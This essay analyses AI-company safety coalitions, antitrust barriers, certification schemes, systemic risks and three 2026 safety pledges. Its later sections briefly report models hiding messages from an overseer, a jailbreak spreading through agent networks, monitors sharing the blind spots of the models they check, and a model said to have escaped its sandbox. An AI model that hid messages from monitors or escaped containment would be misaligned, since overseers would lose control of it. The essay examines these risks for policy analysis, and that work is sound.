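Felstead worries that the law will deter cooperation even where that cooperation would survive a court challenge. Developers are in a race, and each may cut back on safety because it expects the others to do so. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company's lawyers may advise against talking to competitors about it. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on this in 2024. From 2000 until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising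 that consumers may benefit when competitors collaborate.

Felstead proposes two remedies. Congress could pass a law modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research, with safe harbours that specify when companies are protected. Regulators could also use their existing powers to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they consider acceptable.

An antitrust safe harbour for AI could borrow from three precedents, provided that it still left firms liable if they discussed prices or divided up customers. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their antitrust liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A 2015 cybersecurity law exempted companies from antitrust rules when they exchanged information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The Justice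 Department also lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a planned collaboration.

Legal uncertainty is a smaller obstacle to some forms of cooperation than to others. The Forum's agreement exists without any new law, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025. The uncertainty therefore seems to make sharing jailbreaks and running tests slower and more work, but not to prevent them. A joint promise to pause development is riskier because it directly limits what the companies sell.

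This complicates the argument for a narrow agenda. Supporters present it as the most useful work that rival companies can do together, but it is also the work that the companies' lawyers can most easily approve. If Congress adopted Felstead's remedies, the companies might be able to agree on more than they do now.

### Private governance with public oversight

Ball proposes another way to make cooperation easier. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. To earn a certificate, a developer would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would be protected from tort liability (being sued for harm) when customers misuse its models.

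Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer would be protected if it were certified, but would otherwise have to defend itself under ordinary law. The hospital could still sue the criminal. The protection would not cover other kinds of law, such as civil rights or consumer protection.

Ball wants the government to authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers might choose the most lenient one, which would encourage the others to lower their standards. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but their effectiveness would depend largely on whether the government was willing to withdraw a bad certifier's authority.

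The certifiers would examine the whole company. Ball prefers this to regulating individual models because developers now update models almost weekly and a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer advanced. A certifier could examine a firm's internal models, research practices and security as well as its latest release. Competitors could also share safety research through the certifier, which would reduce the antitrust risk.

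The proposal fits the narrow agenda because it focuses on physical harm and property loss. Ball would let lawmakers add other harms, such as algorithmic bias, only if developers received matching legal protection, so each addition would take away someone's right to sue.

The size of the incentive is hard to get right. Few developers would seek a certificate if courts rarely held them responsible for their customers' crimes, because the protection would be worth little. If courts did so often, more developers would want the protection, but victims would lose more valuable claims. The public benefits only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for those lost claims.

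### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further than the Forum by setting common rules. It began with Hassabis's essay of 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within a few years, and calls for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers.

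Under his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* lists cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards among the subjects of the tests, which the body would update every quarter. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become mandatory for any model sold in the United States. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

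Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would also have overseen the new body. Kahn explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, although the SEC may seem an odd choice for judging bioweapons tests.

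The federal version then stalled. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed the idea. According to Stan, the order also lacked enough support inside the administration. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved, and the three companies went ahead without federal oversight.

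Besides its work on outside testing, incident reports and auditors, the Authority would specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. This could be one of its most useful tasks, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone says what a thorough test involves.

The Authority might also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up, and its director resigned in July after about three months in the job. A second set of tests could fill gaps or just make developers answer the same questions twice.

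It is not yet clear who would run the Authority. In September the people the working group was considering included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and former technology officials from the Trump and Biden administrations, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano's expertise would be valuable, but the Authority would need a rule about his role in decisions that affect OpenAI.

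The plan's biggest gap is enforcement. The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a developer that failed a test or refused to take one. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. A private body without that legal backing could expel a member, withdraw a certificate or publish the failure. These penalties would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments cared about them.

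The companies do not regard voluntary standards as sufficient. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, six days before the company confirmed that it was working on the Authority. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that has the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The Authority may therefore be a first step towards regulation, though it could also make regulation seem less urgent.

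As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be a plan. Reports in late September gave a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since.

### Could the Authority shut out competitors?

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few companies write rules that their competitors will have to follow.

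The cost of assessments could harm competition. If an assessment cost $2 million, it would take 0.02% of the annual revenue of a developer earning $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. Hassabis's exemption would spare start-ups this cost unless their models reached the frontier. His proposed body would define the frontier by scores on a set of benchmarks and update the thresholds regularly, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Future is not yet written’*.

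Rising thresholds would protect small developers, but they could also exempt dangerous models from testing. A model that can help design a dangerous virus might count as frontier in 2026, yet by 2028 a start-up's equally capable model might fall below the threshold and no longer require testing, even though the virus would be just as dangerous. For threats of this kind, it would be safer to keep a fixed threshold for the dangerous ability and subsidise the tests for small companies.

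Open models raise a different problem because, as Ball notes, their developers often cannot monitor how people use them, and anyone with the weights can remove their safeguards. If the Authority required monitoring, it would exclude most open models, whatever its founders intended. It could instead require a result, for example, that a model give no substantial help with a biological weapon even after someone has modified it. An open developer might then comply by removing dangerous material from the training data. The requirement would still exclude some open models, but only those that could give such help.

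The founders could also share control. Hassabis wants independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board, but the three companies have not settled the Authority's membership rules. Outsiders would have much more influence if they joined before the board adopts its first standards, because afterward they would have to persuade the founders to change rules that already suit them. Published test methods and an independent appeals panel would also help a rejected developer show that it had been treated unfairly.

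A coalition has less room to favour its founders if its rules cover a few severe dangers and use published tests than if they impose a general duty to be "responsible", which a board of competitors could interpret as it liked.

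## The case that these agendas leave out systemic risks

The main objection to a narrow technical agenda is that a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still contribute to serious harm once many people and companies use it. This objection concerns systemic risks in the interaction sense. These risks arise from the connections between AI systems, firms and institutions, so testing one model at a time can miss them.

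Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to map the field in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They started from the EU's legal definition of systemic risk, yet many of the 50 sources of risk they found in 86 academic documents concern interaction, such as "algorithmic monoculture" (the dominance of a few models), dependence on particular providers and winner-take-all competition. They concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, as climate change does. They did not judge how plausible each risk was, so their list reflects academics' concerns rather than the level of danger.

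Common methods of assessing models make such risks easy to overlook. Developers often set capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that these work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Many developers also look at marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to existing risk. Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model already available. After 20 releases, the risk could be about 2.7 times its original level (1.05^20), even if every developer followed the rule.

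### Shared dependence on a few models

Only well-funded companies can train the most advanced models, so there are few such models, and many other firms build products on them. These products inherit the same errors, biases and security flaws, so they can fail together. For example, payment companies that share a model could all fail at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a more diverse set of models, among other remedies. Diversity helps only if the models make different mistakes.

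Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting and might fool people too. But a firm that buys a second model as a backup gets less protection than it might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting their providers.

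The loss can be large when agents share a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 forecasting questions and found that the errors of agents with the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which for ten of these agents is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

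Different companies' models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because all forecasters face the same surprises. For example, two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors. A comparison with human forecasters would show how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

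Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This suggests that someone who applies to 20 firms with different models does not get 20 independent chances. The 20% figure does not measure unfair treatment, because some of these applicants may have been people whom any careful recruiter would reject.

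Investors could face a similar problem. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes AI agents that use 21 different methods to construct an investment portfolio. If all the agents run on the same language model, they could all be making the same bet despite their different methods. This risk applies mainly to the agents' judgements, because conventional software does the calculations. The concern is based on the system's design rather than on actual losses.

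The evidence for shared errors is therefore good, but it comes from tests and simulations, which don't measure how likely a large simultaneous failure is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence of correlated failures among AI agents in actual use. The report, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, covers evidence published before December 2025, when fewer companies relied on agents.

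### Failures among interacting agents

Developers mostly test AI agents in isolation, although agents increasingly deal with one another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

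Sellers can collude without a secret agreement. If two petrol stations use software that adjusts prices in response to competitors, each quickly matches the other's price cuts, so neither gains many customers. The programs may learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and both stations can then charge more. German petrol stations began to adopt such software widely in 2017, and a study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that it raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. An inspector who examined one station's program might have found nothing wrong.

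The German case is some of the best evidence for interaction risks because it involves real customers and prices. But the software was much simpler than today's frontier models. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is speculative or uses simple settings.

Conflict can arise when agents share a limited resource. If one agent takes too many fish from a lake, the others may respond by taking more themselves, until none are left. In a benchmark called GovSim, researchers had language models manage a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

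Small errors can also add up as agents pass information to one another. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles several times in different styles, then answer factual questions using each new version. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which might seem acceptable in a test of one rewrite.

Attacks can spread in the same way. In one experiment with a simulated network of up to a million agents, a single malicious image could set off a jailbreak that agents passed on through routine interactions. The number of steps needed to spread it grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for instance, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

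Most of these experiments used models far weaker than today's, and newer models may manage a fishing lake better or preserve more facts. But more capable models were also better at hiding messages from an equally capable overseer. When researchers asked them to do this, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability.

These risks are an argument for more technical work. A developer could put several agents in the same simulated market or computer network and see what they do. The tests would also need to include competitors' agents, which a coalition could arrange more easily than a single company.

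### Concentration of economic power

AI could concentrate economic power in several steps:

1. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford it.
2. Companies can copy AI workers for the price of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Firms with good models can therefore expand without hiring many people.
3. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies and of the firms that use AI.
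4. The owners use some of this income to buy more computing power and to influence policy, which helps them earn still more.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose AI doubled the size of the economy while workers' share fell to 30%. If total income was originally 100, workers would still earn 60, while the income of owners of capital would rise from 40 to 140. Workers would be no poorer, but they would have less influence over what the economy produced, and a strike would be less effective if AI could do their jobs.

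A test for dangerous abilities cannot detect this, because its result does not depend on how many companies sell access to the model.

So far the data show effects on particular jobs but not a general shift of income away from workers. According to Bengio and colleagues, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between total employment and AI use or exposure. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT came out. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

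The larger claim depends on the forecast that AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and economists disagree about whether it will. Even if it does, the developers may not keep the profits. Some newcomers have built models that match the best at much lower cost, and costs may keep falling as fast as Ball expects. Cheap models would make it harder for a few developers to dominate, but they could also make it easier for other firms to replace workers, so competition between AI companies would solve only part of the problem.

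### Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve people.

Competition with other countries could lead a government to replace many officials and soldiers with AI systems, because these are cheaper and faster. If private companies replace workers for similar reasons, the government would collect more of its taxes from AI profits and less from wages. It would then have less to lose by neglecting education or restricting protests. AI systems under its control might obey orders to fire on a crowd, which soldiers and police officers can refuse. People could still vote, but they would have less power to make the government respect the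 result.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning individual models is enough.

They also argue that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs protects those people's incomes but makes them dependent on the state. Regulating AI-generated media to protect the culture gives the government more control over what people read. Businesses can use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

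The evidence consists mostly of reasoning and historical comparisons. One comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government depends less on taxes. Norway's experience is only partly reassuring, because oil doesn't replace soldiers and officials, whereas AI might.

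The argument also assumes that AI progress continues while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. It may not hold because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and political stability. If mass unemployment disrupted these, progress might slow before people lost most of their influence. This would be less likely if AI could already run the necessary industries by itself.

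Some studies have measured how AI affects individuals. In one, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. But a decline in one skill does not show that people are losing control of their institutions. Bengio and colleagues consider the possible effects on whole societies highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods for measuring them. Of the four mechanisms, gradual disempowerment has the least direct evidence, although it could have the worst consequences.

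### Why a coalition's agenda may shrink

A coalition can neglect systemic risks even if most of its members want to work on one. As an illustration, suppose three companies have to choose a joint agenda:

- Company A accepts {bio, cyber, jobs}.
- Company B accepts {bio, cyber, concentration}.
- Company C accepts {bio, cyber}.

If all three must agree on every topic, only bio and cyber remain. Majority voting would produce the same agenda, because jobs and concentration each have only one supporter.

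Under a consensus rule, a coalition's agenda may narrow as the coalition grows, because a new member can remove topics but cannot add any that the others have rejected. If each member has an independent 80% chance of accepting a topic, the chance that all members accept it is about 26% with six members (0.8^6) and about 7% with twelve.

In practice, AI companies' choices are not independent, because the companies have similar commercial interests. Safeguards against bioweapons can make all their products more trustworthy, but a study of economic concentration might recommend limits on their growth.

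A coalition could avoid this problem by letting members fund optional projects. Company A could then pay for research on jobs without the others' approval. If nobody offered to fund a topic, the voting rule would no longer explain its absence.

A group can also narrow its agenda for good reasons. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and effects on the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects after consultation, to focus on risks at the frontier and to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. It kept its sections on labour markets and added one on human autonomy. Companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the report but could not veto a subject, because the writers had full discretion over its content.

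### Should a safety body take on these risks?

Supporters of a narrow agenda can reply that systemic risks are hard to measure, that other authorities should deal with them, and that working on them would distract from more urgent work.

Measurement is a serious problem for only some of these risks. Researchers can already measure whether different models make the same mistakes, and members of the Frontier Model Forum could do so with models they have not yet released. Simulating many agents is harder, because the simulation must be realistic enough to make useful predictions but simple enough to analyse.

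Gradual disempowerment is even harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of legislation. But laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and managers may still be able to overrule the decisions their company lets AI make.

Bioweapons risks are hard to measure too. Bengio and colleagues report that few studies examine how AI affects actual weapons development, because such studies are expensive and legally and ethically restricted. A coalition that works on bioweapons despite these difficulties cannot reject other subjects just because the evidence is incomplete. A better reason to treat those subjects differently is that a developer can add safeguards or delay a release if its model gives too much help with a pathogen, while it is much less clear what any one developer should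 change if AI's share of the economy rises.

The argument that other authorities should act is strongest for jobs and economic concentration. Governments can pay for retraining, competition authorities can block mergers, and financial regulators can require banks to have backup systems. AI companies have none of these powers. If they tried to reduce concentration by dividing up the market, they might break competition law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the response to gradual loss of control would have to take place in society, for example by making sure people's economic needs are met.

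But these authorities need information from the companies. Bengio and colleagues found little data on how much each occupation uses AI, especially outside the United States, and researchers have limited access to records of how people use it. A safety coalition could publish this information in a common format without setting employment policy. It could also help financial regulators find out how many banks depend on the same model. An independent organisation would have to combine the figures so that competitors could not see one another's customer lists.

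Some problems may also fall outside every authority's remit. A finance ministry might replace lost wages with public payments, yet leave citizens with less political power. No labour, competition or financial authority is clearly responsible for monitoring this loss of power. An association of AI companies would still be a poor choice for the job, because its members benefit from wider use of their products. A parliament or a publicly funded research institute would have less of a conflict of interest.

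The worry about distraction is reasonable for an organisation as small as the Forum, whose biosecurity experts could not easily become labour economists. An AI-assisted biological attack could also happen suddenly, while economic changes may leave more time to respond. That time is useful only if somebody is tracking the changes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the changes could also become harder to reverse, because people would already have lost some of their influence.

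Some work on systemic risks would improve the urgent work. Developers often use one model to evaluate another. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A model that monitors another for dangerous behaviour could have the same weakness.

Suppose a developer uses two safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. That difference matters even to a coalition that cares only about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal it. Testing them together would require mostly the same staff and models as the coalition's existing work. Research on jobs or political power would need different experts and data, so the worry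 about distraction is stronger there.

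## The case that only public authority can make safety commitments hold

Any coalition, whether its agenda is narrow or broad, depends on its members keeping their promises. Critics of voluntary coalitions think companies will keep them only while safety requires little sacrifice. Once it requires more, a company can delay, reinterpret its promise or leave, and nobody can punish it. Three pledges from late 2026 show how much of this criticism is fair: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, and the Dumfries House Principles.

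### Why a promise may fail when safety is costly

Suppose two developers have each promised to spend a month testing a new model before they release it. If both keep the promise, each earns $10 billion. If only one does, it loses customers and earns $6 billion, while its rival earns $12 billion. If neither does, accidents put some customers off and each earns $7 billion.

Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. It earns $12 billion instead of $10 billion if its rival tests, and $7 billion instead of $6 billion if its rival doesn't. So both skip the tests, even if they made their promises sincerely, and each earns $3 billion less than if both had kept their word.

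Now suppose a regulator fines any company that skips the tests $3 billion. Skipping then earns $9 billion if the rival tests and $4 billion if it doesn't, so both companies test and neither pays the fine. Both are better off with this law than without it, which may be one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for mandatory rules. But if the regulator catches only half of all offenders, a fine under $4 billion still leaves a company tempted to skip the tests when its rival runs them.

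A law can also solve the competition-law problem that worries Felstead, because two rivals that each delay a product to comply with a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

The outcome in this example depends on how much a company gains by being the only one to skip the tests. If customers avoided untested models, so that the only company to skip the tests earned $9 billion, it would prefer to test as long as its rival did too, and a pledge might be enough. Each company would still skip the tests if it expected the other to, so outside checks would help even without penalties, by showing each company that the other was keeping its promise. Much of the disagreement about voluntary pledges is about which of these two situations AI companies are in. The answer may differ from one safety measure to another, since holding back a finished model for three months could cost a company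 far more than sharing a jailbreak.

A company can usually avoid keeping a safety promise without openly breaking it. It can choose a friendly tester for a promised independent test, or get around a promise to test before deployment by calling a release to a million users a preview. As a last resort, it can declare the pledge outdated and withdraw.

Developers gain much less by leaving when the law imposes the duty. Meta did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which would not deter the developers in the first example. But the Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, and losing that market could cost far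 more than the fine.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to hypothetical machines that surpass people. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

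The companies promised four layers of controls:

- **Technical controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
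- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- **An independent board committee.** It receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

If a model in training got onto the open internet and the monitoring software missed it, the internal team might discover the gap in a routine check. If the team didn't, the auditor might, and the board committee could then ask why the first two layers had failed. This sensible design addresses a weakness, since AI companies have mostly assessed their own safety work.

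The weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to the board, and none of the four layers involves a report to a regulator or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up this part of the deal as "police yourselves".

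Financial auditing had a similar problem. Companies pay the firms that check their accounts, and after the Enron scandal Congress decided that the relationship was too close and created a board to inspect the auditors. No such board inspects AI auditors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might accredit them, but it would also begin without government oversight.

The six companies have since agreed to deadlines. On 3 December the White House said they would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work up to a month before those standards are set. That may do no harm if they spend January getting to know the company, but an auditor who signs off before the standards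 are set will be judging the company by its own rules.

These dates make delay easier to notice. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that could not name one would face no legal penalty under it.

A signatory that breaks the accord might face other consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his administration awards government contracts and decides which advanced chips Nvidia may export. A signatory might well keep its promise in order to stay on good terms with him. This is a kind of public authority, but an unreliable one, because it depends on whether the president cares about safety at the time and whether he likes the company. A small competitor that breaks the same promise may avoid consequences because the White House is unaware of the company.

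### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call. Reports differ on how many companies signed it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) refers to seven participating companies, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the number as ten.

Ten is correct. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) consists of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Seven companies had executives at the meeting, in person or by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The others presumably signed without attending.

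Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed, along with four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. Japan, Britain and the United States took part in the talks but have not signed. China, Google and Meta have not signed either. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could be quite useful because, at present, one company may report that its model gave "limited" help with a task while another reports "some" help, and readers cannot tell which is worse.

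Other duties depend on the signatory's role, according to ABC Color. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories will work on early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

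The firmest promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. It is less demanding than it sounds, because a company must already comply with binding standards and has nothing to comply with if no authority has set or endorsed any. The promise matters most when an authority has endorsed a standard without making it law.

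Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. A shared limit might be that no company releases a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by itself. Without such limits, each company that promised a shutdown mechanism will decide for itself when to use it. If a model broke into another company's computers, one developer could shut it down and another could fix the fault and keep running it, and both would have kept their promise.

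Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the declaration's contents are what is needed, but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). His argument is partly about history, so it needs evidence on how companies have treated earlier promises. It is also about staffing, because the declaration makes nobody responsible for reading the published evaluations, noticing when one is missing and contacting the company.

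The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews. A signatory could therefore delay the public repository for years without missing a deadline.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to ask whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, held further confidential talks and published the resulting principles on 4 December. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

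None of the companies has formally signed the principles. Royal sources said the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the launch, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Without signatures, there is some doubt about what each company has accepted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at Dumfries House in September. He was not at the launch, but Nvidia sent representatives.

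The ten principles are broader than the other two pledges. They include sharing the benefits and burdens of AI fairly, creating opportunities in work and education, and making AI safe, honest and transparent by design. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that any decision to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, must be made by humans who do more than approve a machine's recommendation.

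That last principle is specific enough that some violations would be clear. If a hospital let a model reject patients and a doctor approved 400 rejections an hour, the doctor would have nine seconds for each, too little for anyone to seriously call the decision human. But no one is assigned to check. The principles come with no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and the Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

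The drafters themselves turned to governments on the most dangerous subjects. They wrote that red lines on bioweapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, and that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. In September Huang opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company is responsible for deploying its own models safely, but days later he went further than the drafters in one respect, saying that labs that cannot make their models safe should be shut down. Only a government could force such a lab to close if it refused.

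The three pledges compare as follows.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Signatories | Six companies and President Trump | Ten companies, six governments and four civil society organisations | None |
| Main duties | Four layers of internal and external control | Common evaluations, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and incident warnings | Ten broad principles |
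| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 for teams and auditors; 31 January 2027 for minimum standards | None announced | None |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Independent experts and national authorities | None |
| Who sees the results | The company's board committee | The public, if the findings are not sensitive | No reporting required |
| Penalties | None | None announced | None |

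### What the critics want instead

In a signed letter, about 400 scientists from 34 countries have asked for an international body, containment standards and an incident registry. Each of these would fill a gap in the three pledges.

Containment standards are rules for keeping a model inside the environment where its developer trains or tests it. The accord's signatories have already promised that their models will not break into other systems, but each company decides which precautions are enough. OpenAI presumably thought its sandbox was good enough until one of its models escaped. With a common standard, an inspector could check a company's precautions against a list written by someone else.

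A registry would collect incidents from all developers. If five companies each saw one similar escape a year, each might treat it as a freak event, while someone who saw all five would suspect a common cause. The Paris Call's warning system could develop into a registry, but if reporting were voluntary, the most careful companies would report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. A legal duty to report would reduce this bias, provided that somebody checked for missing reports.

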